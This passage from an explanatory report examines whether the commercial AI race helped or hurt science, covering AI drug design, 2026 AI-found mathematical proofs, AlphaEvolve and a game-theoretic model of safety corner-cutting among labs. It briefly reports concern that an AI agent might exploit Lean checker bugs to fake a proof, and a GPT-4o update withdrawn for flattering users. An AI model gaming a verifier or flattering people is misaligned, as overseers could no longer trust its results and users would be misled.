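| How tightly the molecule attaches | Laboratory measurement | Many results, of uneven quality and often private |
| Whether the drug will harm patients | Side effects in people | Limited, and mostly in companies' files |
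| Which protein to attack | Whether blocking it helps patients, known only after a trial | Few clear answers |
| Whether patients will live longer | Survival, measured over years | Slow and costly, since each result is a patient |

The first two problems are closely related to protein folding, and DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs have worked on both. AlphaFold 3 can predict how a small molecule sits in a protein. Isomorphic's later system, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly the molecule will attach. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports that on the test cases least like its training data, IsoDDE placed the molecule accurately about half the time, compared with a quarter for AlphaFold 3. The gap was narrower on more familiar structures. This is rapid progress, but IsoDDE is still unreliable on unfamiliar molecules, including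 those that would make the most original drugs.

Choosing which protein a drug should target is much less like protein folding. A tumour contains thousands of kinds of protein, and researchers often learn whether blocking one of them helps only after years of work and a trial. AI can suggest candidates from genetic data, but there is no archive of correct answers to train it on like the 170,000 protein structures used for AlphaFold. Existing data are often private, which is one reason Isomorphic needs partners. *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the drug company MSD is combining its own data with Isomorphic's system for cancer research.

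This suggests a change to Hassabis's plan. A shared public project could have paid laboratories to measure toxicity and drug effects on a large scale and pressed companies to publish their failures. That might have done more toward curing cancer than another neural network, but it would have been slow.

### From a target to an approved drug

Drug development usually starts with a target, a protein that seems to drive the disease. Chemists find a molecule that attaches to it and alter the molecule until it is potent, selective and stable in the body. They test the result in cells and animals. Phase I trials, usually in a few dozen people, are used to find a safe dose. Phase II trials test whether the drug works in a larger group of patients, and phase III trials compare it with existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. A regulator then reviews the evidence.

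Hassabis wants AI to take over the search for the molecule. As he described it to Abram, a system proposes a compound, predicts how strongly it will attach to the target, and checks it against the other 20,000 or so proteins in the human body, since attaching to the wrong one can cause side effects. The system keeps modifying the compound to strengthen the wanted effect and reduce the others, and chemists make and test only the final candidates. In September 2025 he told Bloomberg that he would like drug discovery to take months instead of years within "the next couple of years" (Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind CEO Sees AI Cutting Drug Discovery From Years to Months* (2025)).

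Studies suggest that drugs take longer to develop than the ten years Hassabis cited to Abram. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drugmaker Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 that a typical drug took 13.5 years from target to approval, including 5.5 years before the first trial. A 2021 report from BIO, an American biotechnology industry group, found that trials and review alone averaged 10.5 years.

His figure of a 10% success rate in trials is a fair average. BIO found that 7.9% of drugs entering phase I between 2011 and 2020 would win approval, while a 2019 study by the economists Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo put the figure at 13.8%. Cancer drugs do considerably worse, at 5.3% and 3.4% in the same two studies.

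### A programme begun in 2023

Suppose a company had started work on a cancer target in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and AI had cut the time needed to design the molecule from four years to one. The other stages in this table take as long as Paul and colleagues estimated.

| Stage | Length | Finished without AI | Finished with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving the molecule | 4 years, or 1 with AI | End of 2026 | End of 2023 |
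| Tests in cells and animals | 1 year | End of 2027 | End of 2024 |
| Phase I | 1.5 years | Mid-2029 | Mid-2026 |
| Phase II | 2.5 years | End of 2031 | End of 2028 |
| Phase III | 2.5 years | Mid-2034 | Mid-2031 |
| Review | 1.5 years | End of 2035 | End of 2032 |

By December 2026, the programme with AI would be about six months into phase II. Researchers would know a safe dose and might have seen some tumours shrink. Making the design stage four times as fast shortens the whole process only from thirteen years to ten. Even if AI designed the molecule overnight, the drug would not reach patients outside trials until the end of 2031.

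Cancer drugs can move faster than this because regulators sometimes approve them on early results when patients have few alternatives. The lung cancer drug osimertinib took under three years to go from its first patient in 2013 to American approval in 2015. At that pace, the imaginary programme would win approval in the second half of 2027. Almost everything would have to go right, and approval would still come too late to support the claim that people would have a cure today if not for ChatGPT.

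### Isomorphic Labs after five years

Isomorphic's record is a useful but imperfect test of Hassabis's wish for many companies like it. The company started in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, with access to AlphaFold and Alphabet's money. In April 2026 Hassabis said it had "like 18 or 19" drug programmes, for conditions including cancer, heart disease and immune disorders.

No patient had taken any of Isomorphic Labs' drugs by mid-November 2026. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have drugs in trials by the end of that year, and in January 2026 he expected the first trials by the end of 2026. At the start of November, the company's president, Max Jaderberg, said its work was still preclinical, meaning it had not reached human trials, and that the company was in its "first innings" (Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*). In its funding announcement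 of 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology but did not name its first drug or give a date for its trial.

Jaderberg also said, "Our hypothesis has been proven." If the hypothesis is that AI can design promising molecules quickly, he may be right, although the company has published little of the data outsiders would need to check this. He can't yet know whether the molecules make better medicines, because only trials can show that.

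Money has not been the obstacle lately. Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November, the last at an estimated value of $50 billion. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) links the latest round to investors' "insatiable appetite" for AI companies. ChatGPT did much to create that appetite, so the race Hassabis regrets has probably helped fund the work he would have preferred. Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson have also signed research deals with Isomorphic.

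Isomorphic has gone five years without a trial, which is close to the 5.5 years that Paul and colleagues estimated for an ordinary drug, so it has not yet shown that it can beat the usual timetable. Under Hassabis's plan, it might have moved faster with more of his attention, since he was also running Google DeepMind for most of that time, or several rival companies might have tried different approaches.

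### What AI-designed drugs have done in patients

Other companies' drugs are further ahead. The best-known is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months, which is close to the speed Hassabis hopes others will reach.

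In a phase IIa trial in China, which the company's researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is encouraging because existing drugs mostly slow the decline. But the groups were very small, the trial was short, and its main purpose was to test safety.

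Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken the drug in a phase III trial. Insilico began the programme in 2019, so reaching this stage took about seven years, a year longer than for the imaginary AI programme in the table. AI saved a lot of time at the beginning, but the trials took as long as usual.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from Takeda, has the strongest results. In a phase III comparison with a rival pill, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14% on the rival, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Takeda has results from nearly 3,000 patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide by mid-March 2027. It is debatable whether this counts as an AI-designed drug, because Nimbus and Schrödinger, the companies that found it,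 relied heavily on physics simulations and used machine learning alongside them. An approved drug had also already shown that the target was worth attacking, so the designers only had to make a better molecule.

BenevolentAI made an acceptable molecule for treating eczema, BEN-2293, but it did not help patients. In 2023 the company reported that the drug was safe in a trial of 91 patients but relieved itching and inflammation no better than placebo.

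One of the most advanced candidates in cancer is zovegalisib, a breast cancer drug. Relay Therapeutics developed it using laboratory work and computer simulations of how the target protein moves. In an early trial, half of 52 patients went more than ten months before their disease got worse. The trial had no comparison group, so it could not show how much of that time was due to the drug. In 2025, Relay began a phase III trial to test whether the drug works better than existing treatment, but the results are not yet available.

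### Why one cure is unlikely

Cancer is more than a hundred diseases in which cells multiply when they shouldn't. These diseases begin in different tissues and depend on different mutations, so a drug that stops one may do nothing to another. Even two people with lung cancer may need different drugs. The cells within a single tumour also differ. If a drug kills 99.9% of a billion cells, a million survive, and some of those may carry a mutation that makes them and their descendants resistant to the drug.

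The history of the protein KRAS shows that knowing a protein's structure can help a lot but is still far from having a cure. Mutated KRAS drives many cancers, but for about thirty years chemists couldn't find a place on it where a drug could attach. In 2013 Kevan Shokat's laboratory in San Francisco found a hidden pocket beside one mutation, which occurs in about one in eight cases of the most common type of lung cancer. Drug companies began developing drugs to fit the pocket, and in 2021 the FDA approved the first one, sotorasib.

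Hassabis could fairly cite this as a case for more AlphaFolds. Isomorphic says IsoDDE can find such hidden pockets, and a system that had found this one in 1993 might have saved many lives. But going from the pocket to an approved drug took eight years, even in a field where approval can be quick. In the trial that led to approval, tumours shrank substantially in 37% of 124 patients, and the typical patient's cancer progressed in less than seven months. Chemists had solved a famously hard structural problem, but most patients' tumours still became resistant to the drug.

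Some cancers are simpler. Nearly all cases of chronic myeloid leukaemia depend on one abnormal protein, and since 2001 the drug imatinib and its successors have given many patients close to a normal lifespan. If several other cancers have a similar single, undiscovered weakness, narrow systems could produce what people would reasonably call a cure for each. These separate cures would arrive over many years.

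### Would better predictions raise the odds?

Drug companies and AI companies disagree about how quickly this will change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promises cures within a decade, while Pfizer's Chris Boshoff describes AI spreading quietly through drug development, according to Newsroom America's summary of a December 2026 report in MIT Technology Review.

Sceptics have the better explanation of why past drugs failed. Richard Harrison examined failures in phase II and phase III trials between 2013 and 2015 and found that 52% happened because the drug didn't work well enough and 24% because of safety. A drug can attach perfectly to its target and still fail because the target mattered less than researchers thought. More accurate structures won't correct that mistake. Checking a drug against 20,000 other proteins won't remove every side effect either, because many cancer drugs harm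 healthy cells by hitting the intended protein there too.

Even if AI doesn't shorten trials, it might help by sending better drugs into them. Consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, led by Madura Jayatunga, found that by the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase I and 4 of 10 in phase II. The next table applies those rates to the averages in BIO's report.

| Assumption | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Review | Approvals per 100 drugs |
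|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 52% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 8 |
| AI improves phase I only | 88% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 13 |
| AI improves phases I and II | 88% | 40% | 58% | 91% | 18 |

If the last row is right, AI would more than double the number of useful drugs from the same number of candidates, which would matter more than saving three years on design. But the evidence is thin. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, which includes the ordinary 29%. Many of the drugs were also aimed at familiar targets, where success is more likely with or without AI. The phase I result is more solid, and it is what one would expect if AI has become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at choosing targets.

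These rates allow a rough estimate of what Hassabis's preferred world would have produced. Twenty companies like Isomorphic, each with nineteen cancer programmes, would have 380 programmes in total. By Paul and colleagues' estimates, about 35% of programmes reach human trials, which leaves about 134. Those would yield seven approvals at BIO's success rate for cancer drugs, or thirteen at Hassabis's 10%. The FDA already approves roughly ten to fifteen new cancer drugs in a typical year, so the twenty companies together would have added about one year's worth of approvals, most of them in the early 2030s.

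If AI doubled the chance of success both before and during trials, the total would rise to between 28 and 54 drugs. That would be a great achievement, and some of the drugs might transform treatment of particular cancers. Hassabis also wanted to wait a decade or two longer for AGI, which would have left time for a second generation of drugs by the early 2040s. Its designers could have learned from the first generation's trial results, including the failures, which would have provided at least some of the data about targets that AI lacks now.

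## Have general models served science better than narrow systems would have?

Probably the strongest objection to Hassabis's regret is that the race has already produced scientific discoveries, which were his original aim for AI, while the drugs his plan might have yielded are hypothetical. Competition since ChatGPT led companies to pay for much larger general models. In 2026 those models solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, in fields where nobody had built a narrow system.

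### Three mathematical results

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points on a flat surface, can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better and conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows no faster than n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n increases. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved this conjecture. The model found arbitrarily large sets with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

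OpenAI was trying this model on a collection of Erdős's open questions. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument and published a simpler version. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

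Erdős's grid comes from the whole numbers extended with the square root of −1. The model used a series of increasingly large number systems, which provide many more pairs at distance one. Number theorists already knew these systems well, but most experts believed the conjecture and had little reason to look there for a counterexample. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, asked whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better and answered with "a moderated yes".

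On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. In both, you pick one number from each row without using a column twice, multiply your picks, and combine the products from every possible way of picking. The determinant adds some products and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that for the permanent, the work keeps doubling as the table grows, even with the best known method. The proofs show that Valiant was right to think no method using only addition and multiplication could calculate the permanent quickly.

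VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic version of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. P versus NP is still open, because ordinary computers can do more with numbers than add and multiply them.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof and wrote the 70-page paper, and that researchers helped with the presentation. Claude also wrote the proof in about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's proof appeared less than four hours later, took a different route and ran to about 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026). Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). Two companies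 had funded proofs of the same theorem and released them on the same day. A shared laboratory would avoid this kind of duplication, although mathematicians do gain something from having two routes to the theorem.

Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, which implies that the prime numbers stray about as little as possible from their average spacing. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

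Alpöge contributed much more to this proof than people did to the other two results. He had been working on two ideas that fitted together in a simpler problem, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the primes. Claude then went further than he could easily follow, and he wrote in the announcement that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). His timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so he built on a competitor's published work. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) thought the achievement surely reflected both Alpöge's skill with AI and his access to better models and more computing power, but could not tell how much each contributed. The commercial race produced those models and that computing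 power.

### Checked in a day, understood later

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. That was far more than anyone could read, but volunteers took about a day to establish that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they had to confirm that Lean's version of the hypothesis meant what mathematicians mean by it, that the files compiled, that the code proved exactly that statement, and that the logic was valid. To check the logic, they ran several programs written by different people in different programming languages. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the tests he ran at MIT, where all 175,187 files compiled without an error.

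One of the checkers, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept false proofs. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), its author, Breitner, explains why people wanted this guarantee. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean, and some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug to avoid doing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he thought the checkers should rule it out.

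Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has been writing a readable guide using models from three companies. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages and still depended on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

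Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and had written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow from it. Most of the benefit of proving it therefore has to come from new methods in the proof, and Williams writes that these are impossible to judge yet because the proof is so long and rough. AlphaFold was useful much sooner, because biologists can use its prediction of a protein's shape without understanding how the network arrived at it.

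In mathematics, the objection to Hassabis's plan is still strong. Between May and November, AI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids, and OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. To match this with narrow systems, a laboratory would have had to choose each field in advance and build a system for it. Nobody would have built a number theory system to solve the unit distance problem, because almost nobody expected number theory to help.

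### A new enzyme and a growing backlog

Biologists have to test a discovery in a laboratory, even when software makes it in a day. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. Together the agents searched for nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Because they had found only a pattern in a database, somebody still had to work out in a laboratory what the enzymes do, and nobody had done so by early October.

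Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed the discovery's originality. He told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

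If Mestre is right about the guidance, the episode is weaker evidence of what agents can find alone, though a search that takes experts 21 hours instead of years would still be valuable. The dispute is hard to settle because biology has few public lists of open problems. When agents find an unusual group of genes, another team may already have the same genes in an unpublished notebook, whereas when a model disproves a famous conjecture from 1946, everyone can see that it is the first to do so.

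Discoveries like these are also a small part of how scientists use general models. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If they work 40 hours a week, the time saved equals the working hours of about 110 more scientists. Nearly half used AI every day. Narrow systems could not have offered this kind of help, because much of a scientist's week goes on tasks such as reading, writing and programming that no single-purpose predictor covers.

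The estimate of seven hours deserves some caution. Google and Google DeepMind, which sell these tools, ran the study with MIT FutureTech, and people are poor judges of the time they save. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the scientists were also estimating their own time savings.

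About 41% of the scientists also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when some stages of research get easier, the delay moves to later ones such as testing. For example, a laboratory that thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test eight adds two to its backlog each month. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses but doesn't speed up testing, the backlog grows by twelve a month, and the laboratory learns no more than before unless it also gets better at choosing which eight to test.

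This is a reason to want more narrow systems. A laboratory with a backlog most needs a replacement for slow experiments. AlphaFold gave biologists predictions that were often good enough to replace one, rather than more ideas to test.

### Where general models fall short

After the Riemann proof, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He meant this as a warning, because developers can test whether they have made AI better. The description also fits the areas where general models have done best. A model that writes proofs in Lean can quickly check whether an attempt works and try again thousands of times, while a drug trial takes much longer to give an answer.

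Williams suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not generalise far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, found some support for this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

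Epoch's staff study the AI industry, so these tasks are not much like research in chemistry or medicine. Two Claude models also did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. But the faults Epoch describes would be serious in a laboratory, where following up the wrong finding can waste a year.

Hassabis expected this kind of weakness. In his conversation with James Manyika, published early in 2026, he said that the hardest part of science is asking the right question, and that AI was not yet creative enough to pose a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis (Hassabis and Manyika). Claude has since helped to prove that conjecture, which is more than most people expected, but Riemann posed it. By Hassabis's standard, the 2026 results are great feats of problem-solving, and the question of creativity remains open. The unit distance disproof comes closest to meeting that standard,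 because the model had to depart from what most experts believed and draw on an unlikely field.

General models also cannot make up for missing measurements. Hassabis told Manyika that the archive of known protein structures held "just about enough data" for AlphaFold, which also relied on a network designed for proteins. A model trained on every biology paper would still lack atomic positions that nobody has measured. Where data are scarce, a larger general model may therefore be a poor replacement for a narrow system like AlphaFold, though the scarcity would have slowed narrow systems too.

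### How AlphaEvolve combines the two

The choice between general and narrow systems is partly artificial, because some of the best systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, use both. Alexander Novikov and colleagues introduced it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and tested it on problems including matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in training and running neural networks.

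Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a shortcut for 2×2 matrices that, applied twice, brings this down to 49. Researchers looking for a better shortcut have to search an enormous number of possible combinations, but can easily check whether a proposed one gives the right answer. AlphaEvolve approached the problem in these steps:

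1. Researchers supply a simple program that searches for shortcuts, mark the parts AlphaEvolve may change, and write a second program that scores the results. Here the score depends mainly on how few multiplications the search achieves.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from its database, including good ones, and puts them with their scores into a prompt.
3. Gemini, the general model, suggests changes to the code. A smaller, faster version of Gemini supplies many suggestions, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
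4. AlphaEvolve runs each changed program and scores it automatically.
5. Promising programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

Gemini writes a better search program, the program finds the shortcut, and exact arithmetic confirms it. After many rounds, AlphaEvolve arrived at its 48-multiplication method for matrices of complex numbers. That is one multiplication fewer than Strassen's method needs, and the saving compounds because large matrices divide into smaller ones. For matrices with 4,096 rows, applying the method six times over takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

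The system needs both its evolutionary search and a capable language model. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they removed the search, and also when they used only a small model. The combination is also more flexible than a narrow system. DeepMind's earlier AlphaTensor, built in 2022 specifically to find such shortcuts, had not beaten 49 multiplications for 4×4 matrices except in a special arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve beat 49 outside that arithmetic, and also improved the way Google assigns jobs to its data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

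Hassabis likes this approach. He told Abram that researchers were "just scratching the surface" of what they could do by combining general systems with ideas from AlphaGo, which also used a neural network to suggest moves and a search to test them (Versolexis). The Riemann proof was produced in a similar way. Claude supplied the ideas, and Lean, a specialised program that people had spent years developing, rejected the mistakes.

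AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can score its proposals. In drug design, a narrow predictor could do this, with a general model proposing molecules and a descendant of AlphaFold estimating how well each one attaches to its target. The predictor's accuracy would then limit the search. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 proposed molecules would work, and that the predictor approves all 10 along with 1% of the rest. It would approve about 110 molecules, of which only one in eleven would work. A more capable general model might lower that share by finding more molecules that the predictor wrongly approves. To raise it, researchers need a more accurate narrow system and data from more experiments to train it on.

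### What would a fair comparison look like?

The best test would give two teams the same scientific problem and budget, with one team building a narrow system and the other using a general model. Independent scientists would then count how many results held up, per million dollars or per unit of computing power. Nobody seems to have run such a test on a range of problems.

The closest comparison is probably Google DeepMind's record at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024 it entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. They scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result. A year later the general model Gemini Deep Think scored 35, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit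 of four and a half hours. That favours general models, but the problems were different, the later system had another year of research behind it, and Google did not publish what either attempt cost.

The figures for actual discoveries are no easier to compare.

| Work | Published figure | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | About 11 days of training on 128 processor cores | Earlier versions, salaries and the experimental structures |
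| Unit distance disproof | Success rates with different amounts of computing | Training the general model |
| Navier–Stokes solution | "Millions", in a headline from Williams's newsletter | Training the general model |
| Enzyme system | About 950 agents for 21 hours | Training the general model and laboratory tests |
| Riemann hypothesis | About six weeks on Alpöge's timeline | Computing, and training the general model |

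The largest cost the comparison omits for general models is training, and the result depends heavily on who pays for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a general model costs $5 billion to train, that scientists account for 2% of its use, and that they spend $10 million running it to get 100 good results. If science pays for all the training, each result costs about $50 million. If it pays for its 2% share, each costs $1.1 million. If other customers have already paid for the training, each costs $100,000.

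People who defend the race tend to use the lowest figure, because millions of people pay for chatbots to help with work or homework and scientists get a powerful tool almost as a by-product. This is reasonable, since those customers would not have paid for basic research. But anyone choosing between Hassabis's world and this one should also ask what else the money could have bought. Abram put the cost of finding one protein structure by experiment at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $100,000 each, the 170,000 structures used to train AlphaFold would cost $17 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent enough on property and equipment in 2025 to pay for about thirteen archives of that size, some of which could have covered toxicity and drug effects. Shareholders would not have agreed to this, so the money would have had to come from governments, which have not offered anything close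 to that much.

Without the commercial race, Hassabis's scientists would still have developed general systems in the laboratory, but with fewer chips, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably have come later rather than never. Patients need new drugs more urgently than mathematicians need proofs, and general models have so far done their most impressive work in mathematics, where a ten-year delay would have harmed the fewest people. The larger loss from slower development may turn out to be the seven hours a week that scientists say the models save them.

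## Has competition made AI companies less careful?

Hassabis wanted scientists to understand each step towards AGI before taking the next. At Stanford he complained that "the pace of the progress is running ahead of the understanding of it", and McDowell highlighted his fear of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories. Competition has weakened some of the companies' safety promises and probably shortened their tests. But the companies test and publish far more than they did in 2022, so whether they have become less careful depends on how much more dangerous their systems have become.

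### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published nine years before ChatGPT, models such a race, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

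Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds a safe AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies, A and B, have an enmity of 1. Neither knows its own capability or its competitor's, and each capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Company A values its own success at 1 and everything else at 0, so its expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by its safety level.

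| A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 59.5% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 59.5% | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 40.5% | 0.24 |

If both companies take every precaution, neither causes a disaster and each wins half the time. But A can improve its payoff by cutting its safety to 0.9. B's payoff then falls to about 0.41, so B cuts its safety too, and they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5. Neither can then gain by changing its safety level alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The first AI causes a disaster half the time, and each company's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed safe, which is the prisoners' dilemma Hassabis described.

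More generally, companies that know nothing about anyone's capability settle on a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of companies, e is their enmity, and µ is the top of the range of capabilities. A higher µ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners. The next table uses this formula and two others from the paper to give the chance of disaster in different races.

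| Race | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each company knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five companies instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two companies, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five companies, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two companies, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Every one of these races becomes more dangerous when companies know their own or each other's capabilities. A company that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, for example, a company that is 0.3 ahead of the next best chooses a safety level of 0.3. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to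 build. Companies now publish benchmark scores for each model and can see roughly how close their competitors are.

The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. The model has one finish line, after which nothing other teams do matters, and every precaution slows a team at the same rate. The teams can't stop or make an agreement, and there are no customers or regulators to punish a dangerous product. The assumption about enmity is especially important, since halving it takes the two-company risk from 50% to zero when neither company knows its own capability or the other's. An enmity of 1 also seems too high for real companies, because few executives would be indifferent between a catastrophe and a competitor's success. Hassabis told Levin that nobody wants something catastrophic to go wrong.

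Real companies also release many models and can lose customers over a bad one. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because users complained that it flattered them. But customers can only reward the kinds of safety they can see, and they can't see much of what happens before a release.

### Shorter tests and a late report

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time it allowed for safety tests, from months to days according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that testers had six months to test GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week to test newer models. One current tester called this reckless and said OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

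The Financial Times report relied on anonymous sources, and OpenAI disputed that less testing time meant less care. It told the newspaper that it had automated many of its tests and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save time on dangers that testers already know how to look for, but it helps less with new ones. A person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A tester with only a week would probably have missed them.

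OpenAI's own rules are better evidence of what competition does. That same month, it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy for how it handles dangerous capabilities, to say that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce any such decision publicly. The revision makes another company's carelessness a possible reason for OpenAI to lower its own standards, which is how the undercutting in the model begins.

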